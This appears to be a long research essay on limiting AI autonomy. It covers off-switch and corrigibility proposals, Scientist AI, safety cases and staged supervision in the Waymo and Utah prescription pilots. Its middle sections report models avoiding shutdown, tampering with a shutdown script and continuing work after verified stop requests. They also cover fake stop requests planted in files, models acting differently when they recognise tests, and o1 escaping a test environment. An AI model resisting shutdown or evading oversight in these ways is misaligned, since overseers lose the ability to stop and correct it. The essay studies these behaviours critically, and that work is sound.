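The agent and the user do better if the agent runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. When it waits, the user still stops it on version 1.0 and allows it on 2.0. The average result is now (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75, the best they can achieve. So the ideal agent sometimes bypasses its off switch, even though it has exactly the same goal as the user and she makes no mistakes.

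Giving people more information can make the agent wait less. In a variant with three versions, the agent always waits when the user sees only the first digit of the version number. Showing her the full number raises the best expected result from 1 to 4/3, but the agent then runs one type of code without asking. Garber and colleagues also show that a limited message channel can reduce waiting, whereas an agent that can report everything it sees can always defer without loss.

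An owner could require the agent to wait every time. In the file example, this loses 0.75 per run. Garber and colleagues' agent has the right goal, so their game shows the rule's drawback but not its benefit. Someone who saw a 2% chance that a faulty objective would cause a loss of 50, and trusted the switch to prevent it, should be willing to accept the loss of 0.75 to avoid an expected loss of 1.

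### Proposed answers

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that, across a broad class of settings, no single reward whose discounted total an agent maximises can satisfy all five of Soares's criteria. It proposes giving the agent several separate rewards in strict order of priority, with the safety rewards, including one for deference, first. No amount of task reward can then outweigh safety, whereas an agent maximising a single score would forgo a reward of 100 for obeying a stop in order to complete a task worth 101.

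Almost any action might slightly change the chance of a shutdown, so if the agent counted every such difference, the task reward would hardly ever matter. Designers could treat small differences as ties, but they would have to decide which differences are small enough, and they could still define a safety reward wrongly.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) criticises the off-switch result for depending on an agent that already tries to serve a person's interests, which nobody knows how to guarantee. Its method modifies whatever goal the agent has so that the agent accepts correction. The paper reports that this method meets the first three requirements and the last, and offers an extension for the one about new agents.

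*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes an agent whose goal is to be shut down. If such an agent escaped human control and reached its own off button, it would shut itself down. The main challenge, raised by Soares and colleagues, is that an agent without access to the button might do harm to make people press it.

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes agents that have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent prefers five coins to three in a ten-minute run, but has no preference between a ten-minute run and an hour-long one. It should therefore not give up anything to avoid being stopped early. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland et al., 2026) uses a reward that penalises an agent for repeatedly choosing the same run length, which trains it to choose among lengths at random. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*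 (Thornley et al.), simple agents moving around small grids learned to do this while still collecting coins efficiently within each length.

Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) objects that this indifference makes an agent give up a lot of reward. In one of these grids, the game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button to extend it. An ordinary agent extends the game to collect more coins, but Thornley's agent does so only half the time. If the long game offered 100 coins and the short one a single coin, Thornley's agent would average about 50. People often decide how long an agent runs, and in those cases the loss would matter less.

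### What tests of current models show

Thorstad also doubts that the danger is as well established as these proposals assume. A request to shut down is evidence that something is wrong, and an agent that cares what people want will take it into account, just as a dog may drop food it wants to eat when told to. The off-switch game relies on the same reasoning and has the same weakness, since Carey's faulty agent receives the request but values the wrong thing. Training may settle the matter in practice. *The Veto Variable* describes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's argument that rewarding deference and penalising shutdown avoidance could make corrigibility a stable result of training, and finds that no result yet decides the question.

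In the best-known experiment, Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a shutdown script. Three of the models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) avoided the shutdown in 88 to 95% of runs. Instructing them to comply cut the rate to 2% or less for o3 and GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that the shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its rate to 2%.

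Thorstad gives several reasons not to infer much from this. No serious harm was at stake, it was one study of one task, and most of the remaining resistance came from one model. Two Google DeepMind researchers, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, also eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining exactly how to comply. The models may have been confused about which of two instructions to follow, and that is much easier to fix than a goal that conflicts with shutdown.

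In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted stop requests into recorded coding sessions and let the agent check a signature to confirm that the request came from its operator. In 63,000 tests of seven models, most agents stopped. Overall, the share that postponed, refused or kept working was 0.8% on one set of benchmark tasks, 3.6% on another, and 1.4% in sessions recorded from real developers.

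The researchers also ran the two benchmark sets without any way to verify the request, and separately planted fake stop requests in files and query results that the agent read. These are the results for Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks:

| Model | Did not stop, request verifiable | Did not stop, request not verifiable | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
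| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Fable 5 ignored many stop requests that it couldn't verify, but it almost always stopped when it could check who had sent them. Much of what looks like resistance may therefore be reasonable suspicion, since an attacker who can stop an agent by adding a line to a file can disrupt a company's work. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the opposite problem and usually obeyed fake stop requests.

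Suspicion doesn't explain every failure to stop. In the sessions from real developers, 61% of the failures came after the agent had confirmed the signature. Some agents wrote that the task came first or was nearly finished. When Kimi K3 received a warning to stop immediately because its budget was running out, it tried to apply its fix faster. Biyani and colleagues caution that such explanations don't establish an agent's motive.

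Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Two AI judges gave the benchmark sessions average scores of 0.95 and 0.98 out of 1 for how likely they were to be evaluations, compared with 0.79 for the developers' sessions. The tests also begin only when the request arrives, so they would not detect an agent that persuaded its operator never to send one.

A company that runs today's agents can stop one without its agreement by ending the process from outside, with a fallback ready to take over, as long as the agent has no access to the shutdown mechanism. In the experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, the models could access the shutdown script, and some tampered with it.

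## Systems that produce knowledge but do not act

A program that can only answer questions can't tamper with a shutdown script. Some researchers therefore propose the strictest limit on autonomy, under which the system only turns data into knowledge and people take all the actions. Such a system is a decision-support system, though it may contain far more knowledge than its users have.

### Oracles and tools

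An oracle AI answers questions and takes no other action. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early argument for building one in *Re: Passive AI*, a mailing-list message from December 2005. He argued that a wise user could ask questions whose answers would make later steps safer. An unwise user might ask dangerous questions, but Bostrom presumed that such a person would otherwise build an unsafe system that acts.

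In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) worry that a superintelligent system could direct the future according to flawed goals. Giving such a system safe goals had proved harder than expected, so they examined whether people could control an oracle, a system that only answers questions. They found considerable challenges even there, since an oracle may also have flawed goals and people act on its answers.

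In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought that an adviser needn't have goals. He used the example of Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver can change the settings or ignore it. He called such a program a tool. An agent can make the same calculation of which action would do best on some measure, but it then carries out that action instead of displaying it. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect trickery from a program that only calculates and displays. He thought people should picture advanced AI as a tool by default, and that tools could help them work out how to build safe agents.

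His argument suits software whose programmers wrote the calculation and the display as separate steps, but a language model learns its steps in training. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them behave more like agents, whatever their engineers intended. It mentions a case in which OpenAI's o1 model escaped its test environment to fix broken tests.

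### Scientist AI, step by step

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) agree that current training methods can produce unwanted goals. A model that imitates human writing imitates people who have goals, and reinforcement learning rewards whatever gets results. They propose training a different system, Scientist AI, to explain the world without trying to change it. They argue that an agent is dangerous only if it has intelligence, ways to act on the world and a preference for some outcomes over others. Scientist AI would be intelligent, but it would output only probabilities and have no preferences.

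Suppose an AI agent that runs a city's water supply proposes a cheaper treatment chemical, and Scientist AI has to estimate the risk. If the supplier claims in a brochure that the chemical is safe, Scientist AI records only that the supplier made this claim. It still has to estimate whether the chemical is safe.

A world model then generates theories that could explain the data and gives each a weight proportional to

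2^(−length) × P(data | theory),

where the length is the number of bits it takes to write the theory down. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a longer theory has to explain the data better to compete. Say theory A is that the chemical corrodes old lead pipes, and theory B is that it doesn't affect pipes. A is three bits longer, which divides its weight by 8. But a pilot district had slightly raised lead readings, and these are 8 times as probable under A. The two theories therefore end up with equal weight.

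An inference machine then answers questions by averaging over the theories. If A implies a 10% chance of dangerous lead levels and B implies 0.1%, the answer is about 5%. Ordinary training can settle on a single theory that fits the data. If that theory were B, the system would report 0.1%.

In the last step, the guardrail compares the estimated risk with a limit set by people. With a limit of 1%, it blocks the new chemical. A safety rule can have several plausible meanings ("safe water" might mean water within the legal limit for lead, or water that harms no child), so the guardrail estimates the probability that an action violates the rule under at least one of them. People express their preference for healthy residents when they set the limit, so the system doesn't need to have that preference itself.

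The main weakness is that the method works only if the world model generates theory A. If it doesn't, the estimate stays at 0.1% and the city gets the new chemical. Bengio and colleagues accept that no feasible search can guarantee finding every good theory, and suggest giving the system all the theories that scientists have already proposed. In the short term, they would adapt an existing language model as a guardrail, though this offers weaker assurances.

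### What LawZero has published since

Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). Its most substantial publication since then is *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), which presents a formal safety argument. In the paper, "disinterested" means that the predictor has no stake in the effects of its answers.

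Under a rule called consequence invariance, training must never reward or select a predictor for what happened after people used its answers. A later version may learn from those events, but only as new facts to explain. This removes the incentive to influence users to improve a score, but it doesn't supply missing data, such as whether the applicants a lender refused would have repaid.

The central theorem is an upper bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

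P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with the same training loss, which measures how far a predictor is from the ideal probabilities. C is the most that training can multiply that share. The argument that R is small assumes that serious harm would require many coordinated errors. For example, suppose a predictor could cause a disaster only by underestimating the risk in 20 separate checks, and a random predictor has an even chance of underestimating it in each. About one random predictor in a million would then be dangerous. If training made such predictors 100 times more common, the bound would be about one in 10,000.

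The paper argues that both quantities are small but does not measure them, and measuring R would be difficult because accurate predictors are extremely rare among random ones. All 20 errors could also have a shared cause. For example, if the data contain nothing about some hazard, even the ideal predictor will underestimate it every time. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because its standard for safety is the best conclusion from the available data. It also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or agents built on top of the predictor. The paper states what the software that separates claims from facts must achieve, but gives no finished algorithm for it.

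The guardrail in this version compares the odds of harm if it releases an answer with the odds if it withholds the answer. A guardrail that lets the odds at most double would withhold an answer that raises the probability of harm from 1% to 3%, which roughly triples the odds. It would release an answer that raises the probability from 20% to 30%, which multiplies the odds by only 1.7 but adds more expected harm. Designers would therefore need to consider the starting risk when choosing the limit.

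In another study on LawZero's research page, language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could easily detect when researchers had disturbed their internal activity, often with perfect accuracy. Engineers use one of these disturbances in training, so a model might learn to tell whether it is being trained and behave differently afterwards. The case for the Scientist AI design is still mainly theoretical. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate the design's core components at scale.

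### Can advisers compete with agents?

The essayist Gwern (2016) argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will outcompete advisers because agents are faster and learn better. If a decision takes five minutes of the software's time and five of a person's, removing the person halves the total. If the software becomes ten times faster, the decision takes five and a half minutes with the person and 30 seconds without. So as the software improves, a company that removes the person speeds up the decision by a larger factor.

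The person using the system may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the computer to check for blunders. Gwern reports that from around 2007, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square.

Gwern argues that a system learns more from data it chooses. For example, suppose a machine part fails above some temperature between 0 and 1,024°C. A system that picks each test temperature can halve the range every time and find the failure point to within one degree in ten tests. With random temperatures, it would need about 2,000 tests on average to narrow the range as much.

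But a system can choose a test without being allowed to run it. An adviser could name each of the ten temperatures and a technician could do the heating. Bengio and colleagues propose that Scientist AI suggest the experiments likely to be most informative and that people carry them out. Many of the "actions" on Gwern's list happen inside the computer, such as choosing which training examples to study or how long to work on a hard question. These can make a system more capable without giving it control over a bank account or a valve.

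Both sides cite the Go program AlphaGo as evidence. Gwern points out that it learned from human games first and became superhuman only by playing against itself. Bengio and colleagues reply that it played itself in simulation, using rules it already knew, and that a good world model could supply practice data in the same way. This is convincing for Go, because the rules are simple and fully known. In a hospital or an economy, the system has to learn the rules from data, and if it got them wrong, it would learn the wrong things from its simulations. It would still need real experiments, and an agent that ran them itself could do many more in a day than one that waited for a technician.

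Gwern is probably right that systems that only advise are slower and learn somewhat less than systems that act, though the difference in learning is smaller where people can run the tests the advisers suggest. These objections concern competition and would apply even if every adviser were perfectly safe. They affect safety indirectly, because a company whose rivals have removed their human reviewers will be tempted to do the same.

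### Can an adviser still do harm?

An advisory system changes the world whenever people follow its advice. Gwern shows this with Karnofsky's own example, Google Maps. So many drivers follow it and similar apps that the apps change the traffic, and critics in Los Angeles and elsewhere accuse them of making it worse. The apps have this effect without any hidden goal, and even though each driver is free to ignore the route.

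An adviser with hidden goals could use self-fulfilling predictions to steer events. Suppose a system forecasts a 5% risk that a bank will fail this month. Customers stay calm, and the risk is indeed 5%. If the system had forecast 90%, they would have rushed to withdraw their money, and the risk would have been 90%. Either forecast would have been accurate, so requiring accuracy doesn't determine which one the system should give.

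In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested asking what would happen if nobody saw the answer. For the bank, this gives 5% if customers are calm without a forecast. The method works there but not for a traffic forecast, which becomes wrong as soon as drivers read it and change their route. In the 2026 design, the predictor estimates the effect of each possible announcement, and separate code uses written criteria to choose among the accurate ones. People can inspect those criteria, but somebody has to write them, and preferring the forecast that keeps a bank open is a policy decision.

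If a manager accepts every recommendation, the company effectively has an autonomous system with a delay. Automation bias makes this likely when the advice is usually good. Gwern adds that a plan's summary may leave out a drawback that matters to people, so even a careful reader might approve the plan. An honest predictor would help, because the manager could ask it separately how likely the plan is to cause a particular harm. But the manager has to think of the harm first, or have software that checks a standard list of harms.

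It is also easy to turn an adviser into an agent. A short program can do it by repeating three steps:

1. Ask the adviser what someone pursuing a given goal would do next.
2. Carry out the answer.
3. Add the result to the next question.

The adviser doesn't change, and it needs no memory because the program keeps the record. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could do this to Scientist AI, deliberately or by accident. *Tools want to become agents* adds that an adviser might recommend it. If a hospital asks for the cheapest way to keep its pharmacy stocked, the AI is one of the available resources, and the best plan may be to let it place the orders, a conclusion it can reach without any desire for power.

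Bengio and colleagues would use a second copy of Scientist AI to refuse dangerous questions and answers, together with security measures and laws. A company that keeps the model on its own servers can enforce these refusals, but anyone who obtained a copy could run the loop without them. This is a strong safety objection because the predictor's honesty doesn't limit what another program does with its answers.

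Scientist AI could be used only to check other systems, but *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues from its theorems that such a filter can't reliably block every harmful prompt to a more powerful AI. Bengio and colleagues already require the guardrail to be at least as capable as the system it guards, which leads the critics to ask why anyone would still use the untrusted system. One answer is that companies already run agents that need checking, and Scientist AI by itself can't send an email or repair a server. But keeping the guardrail as capable as the best commercial models would be expensive.

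LawZero intends to build systems that act as well as advise, and *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes these agentic extensions as a direction of LawZero's current research. Separate code that people can audit would take the actions, and the predictor would check them. This design could be safer than an agent trained to get results, but it would need its own safety argument and the same limits on spending, speed and access as any other agent.

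### Where advice is enough

Advice works best when an answer is hard to find but easy to check. A computer can verify a formal proof line by line, whatever system produced it. Gwern gives the example of an AI that picks out promising drug molecules, which doctors then test in trials. A bad suggestion wastes money, but the trial provides evidence that doesn't depend on the AI's prediction. The table compares tasks from this and earlier sections by how hard their answers are to find and to check, and by how much time is available.

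| Task | Time for a person to decide | Independent check before full use | Is advice enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | No fixed limit | A proof checker | Yes |
| Choosing molecules to test | Weeks or more | Laboratory tests, then trials | Yes |
| Changing a city's water treatment | Months | A pilot in one district | Yes |
| Choosing a patient's treatment | Minutes to days | The doctor's own examination, but often no test of the outcome | Usually, if the doctor can disagree |
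| Adjusting a cooling plant | Five minutes, 288 times a day | Fixed limits on each setting | Yes, but it takes a lot of work |
| Stopping a cascading power failure | Too little to react | None at the time | No |

The competition objection applies most clearly to the cooling plant, where Google's operators found the advice too much work to follow by hand. Errors are usually small and the plant can correct them at the next reading, so it is reasonable to automate the settings within fixed limits. For rarer decisions, such as when to replace a chiller, the system could still only give advice, because a person has weeks to get a second opinion.

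## The evidence needed before supervision is reduced

A company that drops an approval step is predicting that its system will decide well enough without it. Even a long record of good results comes from a period when people were still stopping some of the system's mistakes. A safety case puts the prediction and the reasons for it in writing, so that others can look for weaknesses before anyone relies on it.

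### A safety case for small invoices

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) uses an established method that builds a case from claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "at most 1 in 1,000 payments is wrong". The evidence might be an audit of past payments, and the argument is the reasoning for why that audit supports the claim. A defeater is a reason to doubt the claim or its link to the evidence. Whoever writes the case has to answer each defeater, or state how much risk remains and why it is acceptable.

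Suppose the company with the invoice software wants to stop approving invoices under $500 from suppliers it has paid many times, as long as their bank details haven't changed. Its main claim might be that version 12 of the software can pay these invoices without approval for the next six months, with at most 1 wrong payment in 1,000 and losses of at most $5,000 a day. The argument is that this will be true if four smaller claims are true:

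| Smaller claim | Evidence | Possible defeater | Answer to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only invoices of this kind skip approval | Tests of the fixed rule that sorts them | A supplier splits a $2,000 bill into five | Also limit each supplier's monthly total |
| At most 1 in 1,000 of these payments is wrong | An audit of 3,000 payments that found no errors | The auditors missed some | Plant known errors and count how many they catch |
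| A fault can't lose more than $5,000 a day | Tests showing that the bank rejects payments above a daily cap | The software can pay from a second account | Give it access to one account only |
| Staff will notice if errors become more common | A check of 300 payments a month | Busy staff skip the check | Approval returns automatically if the check is late |

The case doesn't cover new suppliers, larger invoices or version 13. These limits make it less useful to the company but much easier to test than a general claim that the software is safe. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers also state which parts of a case are weakest and what changes would invalidate it.

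### How many clean decisions are enough

The audit of 3,000 payments comes from a simple calculation. If each decision fails with probability p, and failures are independent, the chance of n decisions without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

Checking 3,000 decisions and finding no errors supports a claim of at most 1 failure in 1,000. A claim of at most 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 decisions without an error. If the auditors find one error, the company needs about 4,700 checked payments in total, with no other error, to support the 1 in 1,000 claim.

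The failure rate a company needs to demonstrate depends on how much harm an error does. Under the earlier rule for asking a reviewer, if a check costs c and catches every error, dropping it saves money when the error rate is below c/h, where h is the harm from an error. The company therefore needs to see about 3h/c decisions without an error. With a $1 check, that is 300 decisions if an error costs $100, and 30,000 if it costs $10,000. The company in the example set a stricter target than its costs require, perhaps because its suppliers also lose time when a payment goes wrong.

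A clean record counts as evidence only if reviewers would have noticed failures. If they catch 14% of errors, roughly the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands, 30,000 reviewed decisions with no detected failure provide about as much evidence as 4,200 perfectly checked ones. The upper bound on the failure rate is then about 1 in 1,400 instead of 1 in 10,000. Thoroughly checking 5,000 decisions would therefore provide better evidence than reviewing 30,000 at that catch rate.

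For the most dangerous systems, counting failures cannot provide enough evidence. Barrett and colleagues put the usual target for systems that could cause severe harm at around one failure in a billion, and note that no known method can demonstrate this by external testing alone. A controller that decides every five minutes would have to run for about 28,500 years without a failure to demonstrate that rate through operation alone. Engineers therefore also rely on analysis of the design, independent safeguards and control over how the system is built.

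### When the system changes every night

BCOOLER, the cooling controller that retrains daily, makes 288 decisions with each version. Even if none of them fails, the upper bound on that version's failure rate is still about 1%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take 104 days without a failure, but the engineers replace each version after one day.

Even the 1% figure is too low, because the decisions aren't independent. On a mild day, all 288 are easy. If the correlation between any two failures is 0.1, the earlier formula for errors at scale shows that a day's decisions are equivalent to only about ten independent ones. Ten decisions without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%.

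Retraining monthly would help, since each version would make 8,640 decisions and the bound could fall to about 1 in 2,900. But the evidence would be complete only on the day the engineers replaced the version. They could instead combine the records of all versions, but that assumes retraining never makes the controller less safe, which is what they need to show. Barrett and colleagues make the same point about frontier AI models, which developers keep updating between major releases. They cite a faulty configuration update to an established product from the security company CrowdStrike, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024.

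One solution is to base the safety claim on parts that don't learn. If fixed code rejects every setting outside the permitted range, tests of that code remain valid after the nightly retraining. The tests can't show that the settings inside the range are good, so this works only where a poor choice within that range does little harm.

The other solution is to test the update procedure. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows this for medical devices that use AI. In guidance finalised in December 2024, it asks the manufacturer for a predetermined change control plan that describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test each one (including the results a new version must achieve), and assesses the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, but any change outside the plan may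 need one.

A plan for the cooling controller could require each new version to reproduce relationships that engineers know to be true, and to choose acceptable settings on a fixed set of difficult days. If a new version failed, the plant would keep the previous one. The tests have to stay out of the training data, or passing them would mean little.

The 3/n rule then applies to updates instead of decisions. After a year of nightly updates without a bad version getting through, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/365, or 0.8% per update, which still allows about three bad versions a year. The system therefore needs limits and a fallback in case the update procedure misses a bad version. A company that retrains less often takes this risk less often.

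### Testing a new policy on old records

Before a new policy controls anything, its developers can try to estimate its results from decisions that people or an earlier system made. This is off-policy evaluation. The simplest version looks for past decisions that match what the new policy would have done, and gives more weight to those that were unusual at the time:

estimated value = (1/n) Σ [π(a | x) / b(a | x)] × y.

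Here x is the situation, a is the action taken, and y is the result. The old decision-makers took that action with probability b, and the new policy would take it with probability π. Suppose doctors gave a drug to 10% of similar patients, chosen at random, and the new policy would give it to all of them. Each treated patient then counts ten times and the others count zero, so only about 100 of every 1,000 records are useful.

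If nobody took an action, the records contain no examples of it to reweight. BCOOLER's engineers had this problem with the old controller, which followed fixed rules and never tried most settings. A system that explores can avoid this problem if it also logs the probability of each choice, because engineers can then reweight those records for later policies.

The method needs far more data when decisions come in sequence. If a doctor makes 18 decisions about each patient and has a 50% chance of matching the new policy each time, all 18 decisions will match for only about one patient in 262,000.

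The best-known example is a system for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician Learns Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis in Intensive Care*, Komorowski and colleagues (2018) trained the system on hospital records to choose doses of intravenous fluids and of vasopressors, which raise blood pressure. They sorted patients' conditions into 750 states and the doses into 25 combinations, and the system chose a combination every four hours. They estimated that it would do better than the doctors. In records from other hospitals, patients were least likely to die when their doctors had given the doses the system would have chosen.

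This last result has another possible explanation, which is that the doctor and the system agreed more often on easier cases. A patient who responds well to standard treatment is likely to get standard doses and to survive, while a patient who is getting worse may get unusual doses because nothing else has worked. Gottesman and colleagues warn in *Guidelines for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2019) that these evaluations can fail if the records leave out something that influenced the doctors, and that the estimate may depend on a small number of patients.

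Festor and colleagues (2022) later tested whether the same system would make decisions that experts consider hazardous in four situations. It did so less often than the doctors in three of them, with no clear difference in the fourth. They then retrained it with penalties for these decisions, which made it safer still. This is useful evidence about some specific errors, but only a randomised trial could show that patients would live longer.

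Off-policy evaluation is more reliable for rejecting policies than for approving them. If a policy looks bad in the records, or if almost nobody has done what it recommends, the developers know to start with a very small trial.

### Reducing supervision in stages

The remaining evidence has to come from use, so a cautious company gives up control a little at a time.

| Stage | How it works | What it can show | Reason to move back |
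|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | People decide, and the software only records what it would have done | How often the two disagree, and on which cases | Not applicable |
| Approval | The software proposes and a person accepts or refuses | Whether the proposals work when people use them | Errors that shadow running did not reveal |
| Sampling | The software acts, and people check some decisions afterwards | The results of its own decisions | Too many errors in a sample, or an untested new version |
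| Exceptions only | The software acts and refers unusual cases to a person | Rare failures, if somebody reports them | A serious incident or a rise in complaints |

Shadow running is safe because the software's choices aren't carried out, but for the same reason it can't reveal a feedback loop. A pricing system could shadow a sales team for a year without anyone learning how customers react to its prices. The approval stage reveals more, but reviewers tend to anchor on the software's proposal, so they should decide some cases before they see it.

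The conditions for moving back need to be written down before a stage begins, because a manager who has already reassigned the reviewers will be tempted to explain an error away. They also need to allow for chance. Suppose the payments company checks 300 invoices a month and restores approval if it finds two or more errors. If the true error rate is 1 in 1,000, it will find that many by chance in about 4% of months. If the rate rises to 1 in 100, the company has an 80% chance of detecting the rise in the first month. Restoring approval after a single error would increase that chance to 95%, but would also cause a false alarm about every fourth month.

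### Waymo's driverless miles

The driverless taxi company Waymo has some of the best evidence for removing a human supervisor. It first tested its cars with a trained person at the wheel, then removed that person in limited areas before expanding.

Deaths are too rare to show quickly that a driverless car is at least as safe as a human driver. Americans have about one fatal crash for every 100 million miles they drive, so the 3/n rule requires around 300 million miles without one. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated 275 million from the death rate at the time. Waymo's researchers therefore also count less severe crashes, which happen more often. Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. They found 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury (95% confidence interval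 39 to 99%). By September 2025, Waymo had reported 127 million miles and a reduction of about 90%.

Waymo's own staff made these comparisons, and estimates for human drivers are uncertain because people don't report every crash. But the difference is so large that only a very big error in the human figures would remove it.

The miles Waymo's cars have driven come from many versions of the software, so they are evidence about how Waymo tests and releases updates as much as about any one version. They are also weak evidence about faults that rarely end in a crash. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because cars had illegally driven past stopped school buses, where children may be crossing. The cars share software, so the fault could appear wherever they operated.

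### Utah's AI prescription renewals

Utah is trying staged release in medicine, with much less data. Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has used AI to process renewals of prescriptions that a clinician has already written. A patient chooses from about 190 medicines, answers some questions and pays $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). The AI can't start a new medicine, change a treatment or renew controlled drugs.

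The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes three phases of physician review for prescription renewals. Physicians review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every decision afterwards. They then check 5 to 10% of renewals each month. The AI has to refer complicated cases to a physician, and patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

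It is unclear what the number 250 refers to. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describes the first phase as 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine, whereas the draft has 250 patients in total. A total of 250 patients would average between one and two for each of the 190 medicines. A separate count for each class would provide much better evidence, since a system that handles cholesterol drugs well could still be bad at renewing blood thinners.

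The evidence from before the launch was mostly about diagnoses and treatment plans rather than prescription renewals. Doctronic told regulators that its AI had matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases, Becker's reports. The company's only publication on the technology found that the AI's diagnoses matched those of doctors in 80% of 500 telehealth consultations, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Neither comparison tested whether the AI can tell when a patient should stop taking a drug or needs a blood test before a renewal. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks Utah should have asked for data on renewals before the pilot started.

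TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the results for the first five months. For every 1,000 requests, they work out like this:

| | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal (720) | 655 | 65, where the physician wanted more information |
| AI referred the case to a physician (280) | 193 | 87, where the referral was overcautious |

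The 65 cases matter most because, without a reviewer, those patients would have received renewals that a physician wasn't yet ready to give. Many of those renewals may have been harmless. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page, written about three months into the pilot, mentions no disagreement rated above "minor-to-moderate risk" and no reports of serious safety incidents. It also mentions that outside testers found possible weaknesses when someone deliberately tries to fool the system.

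Doctronic's physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. The draft agreement lists this rate as a benchmark but sets no minimum for it. In another Utah pilot, run by a company called Legion, the Utah Department of Commerce requires agreement above 98% on the first 250 requests and above 99% on the next 1,000. Doctronic's early result would have met neither requirement. Even a system that passed the first stage with four disagreements in 250 could have a true disagreement rate of about 3.6%.

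Doctronic now reports 97% agreement with physicians and no adverse events. The company received 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600, according to KUER, a Utah public radio station, as cited by Nonalgorithmic. Even if Doctronic would have heard about every case of harm, and none of 600 patients was harmed, the true rate of harm could still be up to 1 in 200 by the 3/n rule. Agreement with physicians is also an indirect measure of safety, and these physicians work for the company. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the state has begun an independent review. It also describes the pilot as still in its first phase, so physicians were then still checking each renewal in advance.

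If the pilot has stayed in its first phase longer than expected because the results aren't yet good enough, that is a good sign for the design. Other parts of the pilot are weaker. Under the draft, Doctronic would use clinical outcomes to train the AI further, so the version that eventually works alone may not be the one that physicians checked. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, says in TechTarget's article that companies may change a tool significantly after approval with less scrutiny than it first received. The monthly sample might not reveal such a change. If a new version mishandled 1 renewal in 200, a check of 50 renewals would have only a 22% chance of including a mishandled one.

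The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only after the state made it, and asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state continued the pilot but removed some medicines from the list, including one for irregular heartbeats.

Utah has designed its newer pilots differently. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that Nolla Health met the board before its AI began prescribing acne creams and gels in October, and that a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews. Physicians check the first 100 patients' prescriptions in advance, the next 400 weekly, and then at least 10% each month. These numbers are smaller than Doctronic's, which is reasonable because the likely side effects are redness and dry skin. Two other companies need written approval from regulators before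 they reduce human oversight, so reaching a patient count isn't enough. The state has also set up a network of outside evaluators, according to FOX 13 News' *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. The biggest weakness in the Doctronic figures is that they come from the company that wants to move to the next phase, and outside evaluation addresses this.

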